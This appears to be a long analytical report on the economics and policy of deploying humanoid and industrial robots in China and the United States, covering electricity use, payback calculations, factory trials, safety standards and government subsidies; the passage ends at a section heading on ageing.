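China's electricity use grew by 503 TWh in 2025, and less than three days of that growth would meet the needs of a million robots. American use grew by 2.1%, according to *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is roughly 90 TWh, so a million robots would need about two weeks of American growth.

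A humanoid working 20 hours a day uses about as much electricity in a year as an electric car driven 20,000 km. China already has tens of millions of plug-in cars, and its grid has handled the extra demand.

Industrial robots also use little electricity. If the world's 5 million industrial robots averaged 1 kW for 20 hours a day, they would use 36.5 TWh a year, or about 0.1% of world electricity demand.

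Charging is unlikely to overload a building either. If Digit 5 averages 500 W, it has to charge at about 5 kW, but only one robot in 11 would be charging at any moment if their charging breaks were evenly spread. A warehouse with 200 robots would then need about 90 kW to charge them, less than many single fast chargers for cars can deliver.

### What an hour of robot work costs in electricity

At 10 cents per kWh, a robot that draws 500 W uses 5 cents of electricity an hour. The American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, 145 times as much. Even a factory wage of $4 an hour is 80 times as much. Buying, repairing and supervising the robot account for almost all of the cost of its labour.

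Differences in power prices between countries therefore hardly affect where robots are profitable to run. Factories in China and the United States both pay very roughly 8 to 10 cents per kWh on average, though prices vary widely by region. Even at 30 cents per kWh, more than most factories pay in Germany or Japan, the electricity for an hour of robot work would cost only 15 cents.

According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while American prices barely changed. The increases followed a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz that cut gas supplies. If factories paid the full increase, running a robot would cost a cent or two more per hour.

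### Electricity to make robots and train their models

Making a robot's materials takes far more energy per kilogram than moving them around a factory. Smelters use about 14 kWh of electricity per kilogram of aluminium, and battery factories use very roughly 50 kWh for each kWh of battery capacity. For a humanoid with 30 kg of aluminium and a 2.3 kWh battery, that comes to 420 + 115 = 535 kWh. The robot would use that much electricity in less than two months of work.

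Steel, magnets, chips and machining add to this. But even if they raised the total tenfold, making a million robots a year would take 5.4 TWh, about 0.05% of China's electricity use or 0.12% of America's.

Cheap power influences where companies build aluminium smelters, since electricity is often about a third of the cost of making the metal. It matters much less to a robot maker. If a smelter's power price doubled from 9 to 18 cents per kWh, the aluminium in a robot would cost about $40 more, and the robot maker could import the metal from somewhere cheaper. Magnets are a greater risk for countries outside China, because China has nearly all the magnet factories rather than because making magnets takes a lot of power.

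Data centres are the part of robotics where electricity is most likely to run short. Their worldwide electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). The IEA expects them to account for half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030 (*Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*). In crowded parts of the American grid, a new data centre or power station can wait several years for a connection. The US ban on foreign inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, may add to the delays.

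Developers of robot models compete for the same data centres as companies that train chatbots, but their needs are still modest because robot models such as π0 are small by the standards of today's AI. A power shortage would therefore slow AI in general before it slowed robots. It would still affect robots, since developers often start from general models that others have trained.

China has fewer problems with electricity. Its electricity use grew in 2025 by an amount equal to 11% of total US consumption. China also accounted for more than half of the world's growth in solar power that year, and it generated less electricity from fossil fuels. The IEA expects Chinese demand to grow by 5.5% in 2026, compared with close to 2% in the United States. China's state-owned grid companies also tend to build new power lines faster. But American export rules limit which AI chips Chinese companies can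 buy, so they can't use some of China's power advantage to train AI models.

### How many robots would it take to strain the grid?

People who expect energy to decide the race can point to the difference in electricity growth between China and the United States. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States and added over five times as much in 2025. A country that wants hundreds of millions of robots must also expand its mines, smelters, cell factories and data centres, all of which need power. If both countries tried to expand at full speed, the United States would probably face power shortages first.

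The argument is reasonable for the distant future, but it does not explain who is ahead now. Research firms counted at most about 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Even if all of them worked 20 hours a day, they would use less than 0.1 TWh a year. That is too little for any plausible difference between the two countries' grids to matter, so more electricity would not put more humanoids to work in either country.

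American data centres use about 5% of the country's electricity, and utilities in several regions already struggle to keep up with them. If 5% is a rough threshold for when a new use of electricity becomes a national problem, the United States would reach it with about 62 million humanoids working 20 hours a day, and China with about 145 million.

Fast growth in robot numbers could strain the electricity supply sooner. If the United States added 6 million humanoids a year, they would use about a quarter of the growth in its electricity supply at the 2025 rate, and data centres would compete for the same growth. China would have to add about 34 million a year to use the same share of its own growth. SNE Research expects only 53 million humanoids worldwide by 2040, so on that forecast neither country would reach its 5% mark before then.

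## When is a robot cheaper than a worker?

Electricity costs so little that a factory deciding whether to buy a robot mainly has to compare its price with the wages it would save. The usual test is the payback period, the time in which those savings repay the price. The most a buyer should pay is:

highest worthwhile price = payback years × (yearly wage × shifts covered × output relative to a person − upkeep and supervision)

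The wage should include benefits and other costs of employing someone. Output means usable work, so a fast robot that drops every tenth part produces less than its speed suggests. A robot that does half as much as a person per shift but works two shifts replaces one worker.

The Chinese brokerage Guotai used a simple version of this rule. Assuming that a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and that a robot must pay for itself within two years, it calculated that a humanoid is worth buying at up to 160,000 yuan, or about $23,000, according to Chang and colleagues. The calculation also assumes that the robot does as much work as one person on one shift and needs no upkeep or supervision.

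The table varies the output and the number of shifts, and still assumes a two-year payback and no upkeep. The American labour cost is Live in the Future's estimate for Hyundai's car factory in Georgia, which adds benefits and overheads to average pay of $58,105. Yuan are converted at 7 to the dollar.

| Output relative to a person | Shifts | Highest price in China (80,000 yuan a year) | Highest price in the US ($75,500 a year) |
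|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 160,000 yuan ($23,000) | $151,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 80,000 yuan ($11,000) | $75,500 |
| 50% | 2 | 160,000 yuan ($23,000) | $151,000 |
| 80% | 2 | 256,000 yuan ($37,000) | $242,000 |
| 100% | 2 | 320,000 yuan ($46,000) | $302,000 |

Doubling a robot's hours is worth as much as doubling its speed, which is why fast charging and battery swaps matter to buyers.

Upkeep lowers all these limits. Live in the Future puts upkeep for Boston Dynamics' Atlas at about $9,500 a year, or 7% of an estimated price of $130,000. At 7% a year, the limit for a robot that works two shifts at half a person's output falls to about 140,000 yuan in China and $132,000 in the United States.

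Supervision can matter much more. If one attendant looks after ten such robots on each shift, the limits fall further, to about 112,000 yuan and $106,000. If each attendant can look after only two, the attendants' wages equal everything the robots save, so the robots would not be worth buying at any price in either country.

### What humanoids cost in 2026

The cheapest humanoids already cost less than Guotai's limit, but their makers do not sell them mainly for factory work. The table combines prices from Chang and colleagues with figures from ChinaTechNews' *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026) and Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*.

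| Robot | Price or cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | about $14,000 | research and display |
| UBTech U1 | 120,000–990,000 yuan ($17,000–141,000) | companionship |
| Average Chinese humanoid | 300,000–500,000 yuan ($43,000–71,000) | mixed |
| UBTech's full-size humanoids sold in 2025 | about 760,000 yuan ($109,000) of revenue per robot | largely industrial |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | $140,000 to make at first | factory work |

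UBTech's humanoid revenue was about 41% of 2 billion yuan, or about 760,000 yuan for each of the 1,079 robots it sold. That revenue may include software and services, so the robots themselves may have cost less. Even so, UBTech's factory customers probably paid several times Guotai's limit.

Robots used as display models may be starting to do real work. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, judge that the G1 is "finally entering into viable deployments". But the G1 is too small for many jobs that involve heavy parts or high shelves. Tesla's Optimus has no market price yet, since Tesla plans to start volume production only in the last quarter of 2027, according to 中财网's *优必选发布Walker S3 工业人形机器人 加速具身智能商业化* (2026).

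The price of Atlas is also uncertain. Live in the Future reports that Boston Dynamics has promised to keep it below $320,000, while a South Korean research institute estimates $130,000. Analysts cited by Notebookcheck think even $130,000 is too much to replace a skilled worker, because humanoids still lose their balance, overheat and handle objects imprecisely.

At $130,000, Atlas would just meet the payback rule in Georgia if it did half a person's work on two shifts with hardly any supervision. At $320,000, payback would take nearly five years. Live in the Future calculates a payback period of only eight months at $130,000 because it leaves out upkeep and assumes that Atlas works as fast as a person for 20 hours a day.

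### How fast humanoids work

Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, said in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). A person also had to change the robot's hands between tasks. Tam had no reason to make his own product look slow, so his estimate is more believable than most.

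That is still an improvement on July 2024, when a smaller UBTech robot spent 21 days moving materials at a factory of the Chinese carmaker Geely and managed 20% of a person's output (China Daily, 2025). UBTech is aiming for 80% by 2027. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) describes a successor to the S2, launched in November 2026. The S3's longer running time could let it work a whole shift, but does not make it any faster.

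Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that 80% might be enough for factories, because robots take no breaks or holidays. At that level, a robot working two shifts would justify a price of 256,000 yuan in China before upkeep, somewhat less than the average humanoid costs now. Three shifts would justify 384,000 yuan, which is within the average range.

The best-documented trial in a car factory took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Robots from Figure AI took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture, accurate to within 5 millimetres. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. The Miami Herald reports that the pilot used two robots. Together they worked fewer hours than one full-time worker would have in the same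 11 months.

Figure set three targets: a cycle time of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. It did not publish how close the robots came to any of them, but their speed can be roughly estimated from its totals. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours works out to an average of 150 seconds per cycle, a little over half the required pace. The robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the welding line, so they could probably work faster.

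BMW's own announcement, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, is no more specific. It calls the pilot a success and describes a new task for Figure's next model, sorting parts into a trolley in the order the assembly workers need them. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW vice-president, showed that robot to reporters in June 2026 and said that humanoids were "still slower than humans" but advancing fast, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that BMW is also testing two humanoids in Leipzig.

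### Better results on narrow tasks

The most impressive claims come from CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries. Since December 2025, humanoid robots at its Luoyang factory have plugged in connectors to test finished battery packs. *CATL Unveils AI-Powered ‘Moz’ Robots in Battery Production* reports a success rate of over 99% and three times a person's throughput. But Günnel's *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL* reports that CATL also says the robots take as long per cycle as an experienced worker.

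Both claims can be true if the robots work around the clock. CleanTechnica's *Humanoid Robot Battery Production* (2025) describes the threefold figure as a *daily* workload, and a robot that matches one worker's speed over three shifts does the work of three people. After upkeep, such a robot would be worth about 420,000 yuan in China, enough to buy an average Chinese humanoid. So a humanoid can pay for itself even at Chinese wages if it has a single, well-defined task and rarely stops.

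CATL has reasons to favour the robots, though. Its founder backed Spirit AI, the startup that developed them, according to Tang in *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*. AutoTechInsight's *CATL partners Galbot to deploy humanoid robots on battery production line* reports that CATL also supplies robot batteries, including those in a heavy-load Galbot humanoid it has begun using on another line. To check the payback, an outsider would need to know what the Luoyang robots cost and how many people look after them.

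Other Chinese companies report good results on equally narrow tasks. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), PIABOT Robotics says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. On another line, the G2 tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds per part, compared with about 18 for a worker. If it kept up that pace, it would produce 40% more than a person, but 12.9 seconds is its best time rather than its average.

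One perfect shift is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A robot that averages three errors per 2,283 tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing that many without an error. To show that a robot rarely needs help, a company would have to publish results for weeks of ordinary shifts, including every time someone had to step in.

Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu, a sewing-technology company, says its robots successfully separate pieces of fabric 97% of the time, for one type of fabric and one kind of product. It also says they would pay for themselves in about 18 months, but Xinhua, which reported the estimate, gives neither the robots' price nor the wage behind it.

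A robot that succeeds 97% of the time can still need a lot of supervision. At 300 pieces an hour, it would fail nine times an hour. If each failure took someone a minute to fix, one attendant could look after at most six robots. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots can do individual steps well but can't run a whole production process without people.

Figure's robots also did much worse in places they had never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Without training on a dataset of human behaviour, they completed 9%. That is rapid progress, but a person would still have to finish almost half of the jobs.

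Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots into Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years. They are due to start in Georgia in 2028, arranging parts in order, and should move on to assembly by 2030. For now, trainers steer the robots by remote control at a centre next to the Georgia factory (IT之家, *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂*, 2026). The centre began pilot operations in June 2026 (Lee, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, 2026). Hyundai has no production results yet, so its reported claim that Atlas will be three times as efficient as a person at such tasks is a forecast.

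### Why factories still mostly buy ordinary robots

An industrial robot costs $20,000 to $150,000, compared with $50,000 to $500,000 for a humanoid, according to VerWey. But the industrial robot itself is often the smaller part of the total cost. The factory also needs a gripper, fixtures to hold each part precisely in place, conveyors, safety fences, programming and testing. Engineers call all of this "integration", and a common rule of thumb is that it costs one to two times as much as the robot.

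Suppose an arm costs $50,000 and integration another $100,000. If the arm does one person's job on each of two shifts, it saves $151,000 a year at the American labour cost and pays for itself in about a year. At the Chinese labour cost, the same installation would take more than six years to pay for itself.

Chinese factories nevertheless install far more robots than American ones, partly because they pay much less for the whole installation. Ben Armstrong, who heads MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that deploying a robot in China costs "just a fraction" of what it costs in the United States. He credits China's dense network of toolmakers and equipment suppliers. Cheap installation may therefore do more for Chinese automation than cheap humanoids. Wu (2026), in *China’s real robot revolution is not about humanoids*, also sees China's main strength outside humanoids.

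Ordinary robots do most of the useful work because they have to do little beyond the task itself. A welding arm repeats one movement for years on parts that always arrive in the same position, and it runs on mains power. Wheeled machines have similar advantages. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads trucks and containers in warehouses, moved more than 20 million boxes between its launch in 2023 and January 2026, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). VerWey finds that humanoids rarely outperform people in warehouses.

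At Hyundai's Georgia factory, autonomous carts have largely replaced forklifts, and flat robots slide under finished cars and carry them to the test stations. At many stages, cars are built with nobody in sight, though people still do crucial jobs (Hansen, 2026, *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*).

Humanoids could save much of the integration cost, though there is little evidence of this so far. A robot that can use the same racks, trolleys and doors as a person needs fewer changes to the building, and when the product changes, the factory can teach it a new task instead of rebuilding a line. This would help most in factories that make small batches or change products often. But Figure needed up to ten months to get its robots into full operation on a single task at BMW, and Xinhua reports that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards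 also makes humanoids more expensive to integrate.

Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. BMW, Hyundai and Mercedes-Benz want them to sort or handle parts, but Armstrong thinks there are often cheaper ways to automate such work, and calls humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, because its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, thinks wheels can be much more useful in a car factory.

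### High wages can justify expensive robots

By the payback rule, a humanoid can pay for itself much sooner in a high-wage country, even if it costs more there. Suppose one costs $60,000 in China and $132,000 in the United States, 2.2 times as much, which is the ratio SemiAnalysis found for a simple robot arm. If it does half a person's work on each of two shifts and annual upkeep costs 7% of its price, it pays for itself in two years in Georgia. In a Chinese factory where a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year, it takes more than eight years. The strongest demand may therefore come from countries where robots are expensive to build.

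Hyundai's Korean production workers cost about 90 million won ($65,000) a year, according to Live in the Future, and their union puts the price of an Atlas robot at 200 million won. The union calculates that one robot working around the clock would replace three workers. At that rate, it would pay for itself in about nine months. If the robot worked two shifts at half a person's output, it would take over two and a half years, which is still much shorter than in China.

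When a factory can't fill a job, a robot can be worth more than a worker's pay, because the factory would otherwise lose the output. Lou says Chinese garment factories can't recruit or keep enough workers. UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, expects humanoids to start with harsh jobs that are hard to fill, according to CnTechPost's *UBTech CEO says robots will first replace hard-to-fill factory jobs* (2026). A Chinese factory with permanent vacancies might reasonably pay more for a robot than Guotai's limit.

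Purchases of humanoids do not yet follow the payback rule. Chinese customers bought most of the world's humanoids in early 2026, although each robot saves less in China than in the United States or South Korea. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis said in January that most humanoids deployed in China were in government-sponsored research centres. Tam said that manufacturers were ordering UBTech's robots to avoid falling behind their competitors. Some local governments also subsidise purchases.

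If buyers start to insist on a two-year payback, the most important market will depend on the robot's price. For a humanoid that works two shifts at half a person's output with almost no supervision, the most a buyer could pay, after allowing for upkeep, is about $132,000 in the United States but only $20,000 in China. Most humanoids capable of factory work now cost more than $20,000, so they have better commercial prospects in the United States, provided they need little human help. Below $20,000, China would be the larger market, because it has about nine times as many manufacturing workers.

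## How do safety rules and government money change the speed of deployment?

Subsidies can speed up deployment by making otherwise unprofitable robots worth buying, while safety rules can delay it even when a robot is profitable. Safety rules currently matter far more for humanoids than for industrial robots, because the usual response to danger is to switch the machine off, which can make a humanoid lose its balance and fall.

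### Why switching off a legged robot is dangerous

An industrial arm is easy to stop safely. When someone opens the gate in its fence, the controller cuts power to the motors, brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays where it is. A robot on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls. Brakes wouldn't help much, since a robot that freezes in mid-step can still tip over.

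If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled over, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but at 70 kg it could still badly injure anyone within a couple of metres. In an article on Stacker, Agility Robotics co-founder Jonathan Hurst gives this risk as the reason for the barrier around the company's Digit robot.

A humanoid can instead get down before its power goes off. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Agility's new Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. But the sensors, computer, motors and battery then all have to work for another second or two. The maker therefore has to prove that much of the robot works, not just a switch, as with a robot arm.

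Engineers express this proof as a failure rate. Digit's safety controller meets "performance level d", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At that limit, 10,000 robots working 5,000 hours a year would have 50 such failures a year, though each would matter only if someone were in danger at the time. A company can demonstrate such a rate much more easily for a simple circuit than for an AI model that decides where to put the robot's feet.

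Kneeling also takes time, and therefore space:

minimum distance = walking speed × (time to detect a person + time to reach a safe position) + robot's reach

Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers 0.8 metres if a robot needs half a second to detect them and stop, and 3.2 metres if it needs two seconds to detect them and kneel. A robot that kneels and has a reach of one metre would therefore have to detect people more than four metres away, which is difficult among shelves and blind corners.

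Every humanoid that Agility has deployed works behind physical barriers, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. Digit 5 is supposed to share a space with people at a safe distance, which the company calls "cooperative safety". This does not imply that the robot can work in close contact with people, such as by handing someone a box. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) treats cooperative safety as a milestone for the industry.

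A wide, heavy base on wheels avoids most of the problem because it stays upright without power. Companies that prefer wheels to legs, such as General Motors, can therefore also show more easily that their robots are safe.

### What the rules require

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main gap for legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots | published in 2025 | does not cover the risks of moving around |
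| ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively | committee draft at the last recorded stage | covers only workplaces closed to the public |
| EU Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 | no European standard for balancing robots yet |
| US General Duty Clause | in force | does not mention robots |
| China's mandatory humanoid standards | ministry is consulting on plans to draft nine | none in force |

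ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including the gripper and fence. Companies must identify the hazards, choose safeguards and check that they work. The 2025 edition adds limits, previously in a separate document, on how hard a robot may press against a person.

Legged robots in factories had no safety standard of their own when ISO, the international standards body, proposed a new standard. ISO explained in its proposal that ISO 10218 leaves out mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply to factories.

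Agility proposed the new standard, 25785-1. The Serbian standards institute's entry, *ISO/WD 25785-1*, lists it as a working draft in June 2025, and it had become a committee draft by June 2026. National standards bodies still have to vote on at least one later version, so publication before the second half of 2027 would be quick. According to ISO's summary, the draft does not cover homes, freezers or robots that a person steers the whole time. A later second part will cover installing these robots in a workplace.

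In the European Union, the maker has to assess the risks, document its solutions and put a CE mark on the robot before selling it. If the maker follows an officially recognised European standard, the authorities presume that the robot complies. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 25785-1 as a planned European standard, but until it is ready, each maker has to work out its own way to show that its robot complies.

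The EU's new Machinery Regulation adds cybersecurity rules and requires an outside body to examine machines that use "self-evolving" machine learning for safety functions. Manufacturers can avoid the examination by using AI to plan a robot's movements and simpler software to stop the robot. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

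American law does not require anyone to approve a robot in advance. The General Duty Clause obliges employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can penalise those that don't. Employers usually rely on voluntary standards to show that they took enough care. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a 2026 addition to the mobile robot standards that sets out the duties of companies using the robots. Agility Robotics says it designs its Digit robot to satisfy the General Duty Clause and that an audit included on-site checks for mechanical and electrical hazards.

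China is trying to write rules specifically for humanoids. Its industry ministry set up a standards committee in late 2025, with the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot among its vice-chairs. In August 2026 the ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

On 2 December the ministry went further and proposed nine mandatory standards, including electrical and mechanical safety. The notice, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), gives the public one week to comment. According to Xinhua, the standard on ethics would require robots to keep reminding people that they are dealing with a robot, ask before intimate physical contact and carry a code that nobody can alter. Chinese rules generally allow two years for drafting a mandatory standard,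 so these are unlikely to bind makers before the end of 2028.

### From purchase to shared work

Suppose a factory wants a two-legged humanoid to carry boxes in an aisle that people also use.

In China, a factory can order a humanoid robot from dozens of local makers. General work-safety law applies, but the robot does not have to pass a test specific to humanoids. It can start work behind a fence once the factory and the supplier have made the area safe. Most of the delay comes from teaching the robot the job and making it reliable.

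In the EU, a robot's maker must finish its risk assessment and technical file before delivery. The company that adds a gripper and shelves must then assess the whole installation. Certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland sell help with both assessments. If the maker uses self-evolving AI for a safety function after January 2027, it will also need an outside examination. That could add months, because few examiners have experience with humanoids.

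In July 2026, the US government banned humanoid robots made abroad, according to AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026), so the first delay for an American factory may be finding a robot. No official has to approve the installation, but the factory's own safety staff and insurer will probably want evidence that the robot is safe, because the employer is liable if it hurts somebody.

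In every country, the hardest step is removing the barriers between robots and workers. Figure AI's robots needed up to ten months to reach full operation on a single task at BMW, so paperwork is probably not the main delay while a robot works apart from people. When robots and people work together, the factory has to show that the robot won't fall on anyone, and it has no finished standard to follow. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that makers expect to remove the barriers within 18 months but that the standards are far from ready.

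*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and far fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

Safety law therefore explains little of China's lead. The missing standard holds back makers in all three places, and Chinese companies that want to export will need it too. Under the present rules, American factories install industrial robots at about the same rate per worker as Chinese factories. *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, nevertheless lists fragmented regulation among the obstacles to American adoption. China could still gain an advantage in humanoids if its officials tolerate them working alongside people earlier, but a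 serious accident could quickly change the officials' minds.

### What the Chinese government pays for

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, sets priorities but does not set a budget for robots. Thousands of regional and industry plans have to follow it, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The IFR takes the plan to mean that humanoid robots will become commercial only towards the end of the period.

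Much of the money comes through investment funds. A national guidance fund announced in 2025 aims to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over 20 years, but it also covers quantum computing, hydrogen and other technologies. The city of Beijing has a 15-year fund of 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) for AI and robotics, and Shanghai's fund for AI-powered robots started with 560 million yuan (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025, *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots*). Spread evenly, Beijing's fund comes to about 6.7 billion yuan a year. It buys stakes in companies, so the city may get some of the money back.

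Subsidies to buyers affect deployment more directly. Some local governments pay up to 30% of a project's cost. A humanoid that costs 300,000 yuan and does half a person's work on each of two shifts saves 80,000 yuan a year before upkeep of about 21,000 yuan, so it pays for itself in 5.1 years. A 30% subsidy cuts that to 3.6 years, which is still too long for a factory that requires payback within two years.

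The same subsidy can decide whether a company buys an ordinary robot arm. If an installation costs 400,000 yuan and saves 160,000 a year, the subsidy shortens the payback period from 2.5 years to 1.75. Subsidies of this size mainly help robots that almost pay for themselves already, and in China those are mostly industrial robots.

For humanoids, public purchasing probably matters more. In November 2025 UBTech won a contract worth 264 million yuan from a robot centre in Guangxi, southern China, for humanoids that will work at border crossings and elsewhere. That equals almost a third of the company's humanoid revenue for the year. Earlier that year a subsidiary of the state-owned phone company China Mobile awarded contracts worth 124 million yuan to AgiBot and Unitree. Local governments also pay for centres that collect training data from robots.

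In June 2026 China's industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies started a programme to get humanoids into regular use in selected workplaces by the end of the year. The programme also aims for the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000, Xinhua reports. State-owned companies can provide many of those workplaces, even where a private factory would find the robots too expensive.

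### Programmes elsewhere

The sums below show what governments emphasise, but they can't be compared directly because some include private money and others cover much more than robots.

| Country | Programme | Sum | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing fund | 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) over 15 years | stakes in AI and robot companies |
| Japan | domestic AI programme | about 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) over five years | AI models, including ones for robots |
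| South Korea | Fourth Basic Plan on Intelligent Robots | over 3 trillion won ($2.2 billion) by 2030, public and private | parts, skills and a target of 1 million robots |
| EU | Horizon Europe robotics programme | about $180 million for 2023–2025 | research |
| United States | Pentagon request for 2026 | $13.4 billion | military autonomous systems |

Japan also subsidises buyers, more generously than many Chinese cities do. Small companies can get back up to half the cost of approved labour-saving machines. Yet Japanese factories installed 19% fewer industrial robots in 2025, so the subsidy did not make up for weak investment.

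The United States had no formal federal robotics strategy as of September 2026, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*. Federal agencies spend a lot on robotics, but each has its own purpose, such as basic science, space or defence. The National Robotics Initiative, which ran from 2012 to 2022, funded research across several agencies but was not a plan for getting robots into factories.

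Several US proposals on robotics do not amount to a strategy. In December 2025, Robotics and Automation News reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on robotics for 2026. The order that followed in October is about trade, and it calls for talks on robot imports and allows tariffs after 180 days (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). In June, senators introduced a bill to create a commission that would recommend a strategy (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy*).

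The National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing belongs to SCSP and is not a government body. Its preliminary report in October concluded that America leads in robotics innovation but is not on track to lead in AI-powered machines (findings announced in SCSP, 2026).

Since 2025, American buyers can deduct the full cost of a new machine from their taxable income in the first year rather than over several years. At a 21% tax rate and 8% interest, this is worth about 4% of the price, far less than a 30% subsidy. The industry group A3 wants further tax incentives, along with a federal robotics office.

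### Do subsidies put more robots to work?

The best-known evidence that Chinese policy increases robot use comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Robots pay off sooner where wages are high, so ITIF compared the number of robots in each country's factories with the number expected from wages alone. In 2023, using data for 2021, it found that Chinese manufacturers used 12 times as many robots as American ones after adjusting for wages. It attributed much of this difference to Chinese government support.

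That estimate is too high because it relies on the old figures for China's robot density. The IFR's correction cut China's density to a little over a third of its former level. If the same correction applies to 2021, ITIF's ratio falls from 12 to about 4. China would still use far more robots than expected for its wage level, but it would no longer use more per worker than the United States.

Subsidies may explain only part of the remaining gap. Chinese factories pay less to install a robot, and many of them make electronics and cars, the industries that use the most robots everywhere. ITIF's method does not separate the effects of these causes. A better test would compare similar Chinese cities before and after some of them introduced subsidies.

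Research on Chinese subsidies in general is less encouraging. Branstetter, Li and Ren, in *Picking Winners?* (2022), studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and recipients' productivity later grew more slowly. Even subsidies for upgrading equipment were not associated with faster productivity growth. The study does not single out robots, and governments may have been helping companies already in trouble, but it gives reason to doubt that subsidised machines are always useful.

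Subsidized industrial robots in China seem unlikely to stand idle on a large scale, although critics object that subsidies lead to idle machines. A 30% subsidy leaves the buyer to pay the other 70%, and a company would rarely spend that much on a robot it didn't intend to use. Robot counts can't be used to check this, because the IFR generally assumes that an industrial robot works for 12 years and does not check whether it is running.

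The objection is stronger for humanoids, because public bodies often pay the whole price. The many humanoids in government-sponsored research centres may be in use, but they don't replace labour. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that competition between provinces could waste money, as it did with electric cars, though they add that the same competition helped produce a world-leading car industry. Public orders also give parts makers a reason to expand before private demand arrives. But if factories don't start buying humanoids with their own money, those orders will have raised China's robot count without increasing its output much.

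## Do ageing, unions and public opinion decide who uses robots?

South Korea and Germany, which have more robots per factory worker than almost any other country, are ageing quickly and have powerful unions in their car industries. Ageing encourages companies to buy robots because it makes factory workers scarce. Unions can also encourage companies to buy robots by raising wages, but they can discourage it if their members refuse to work alongside the machines.

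### Why ageing countries buy more robots

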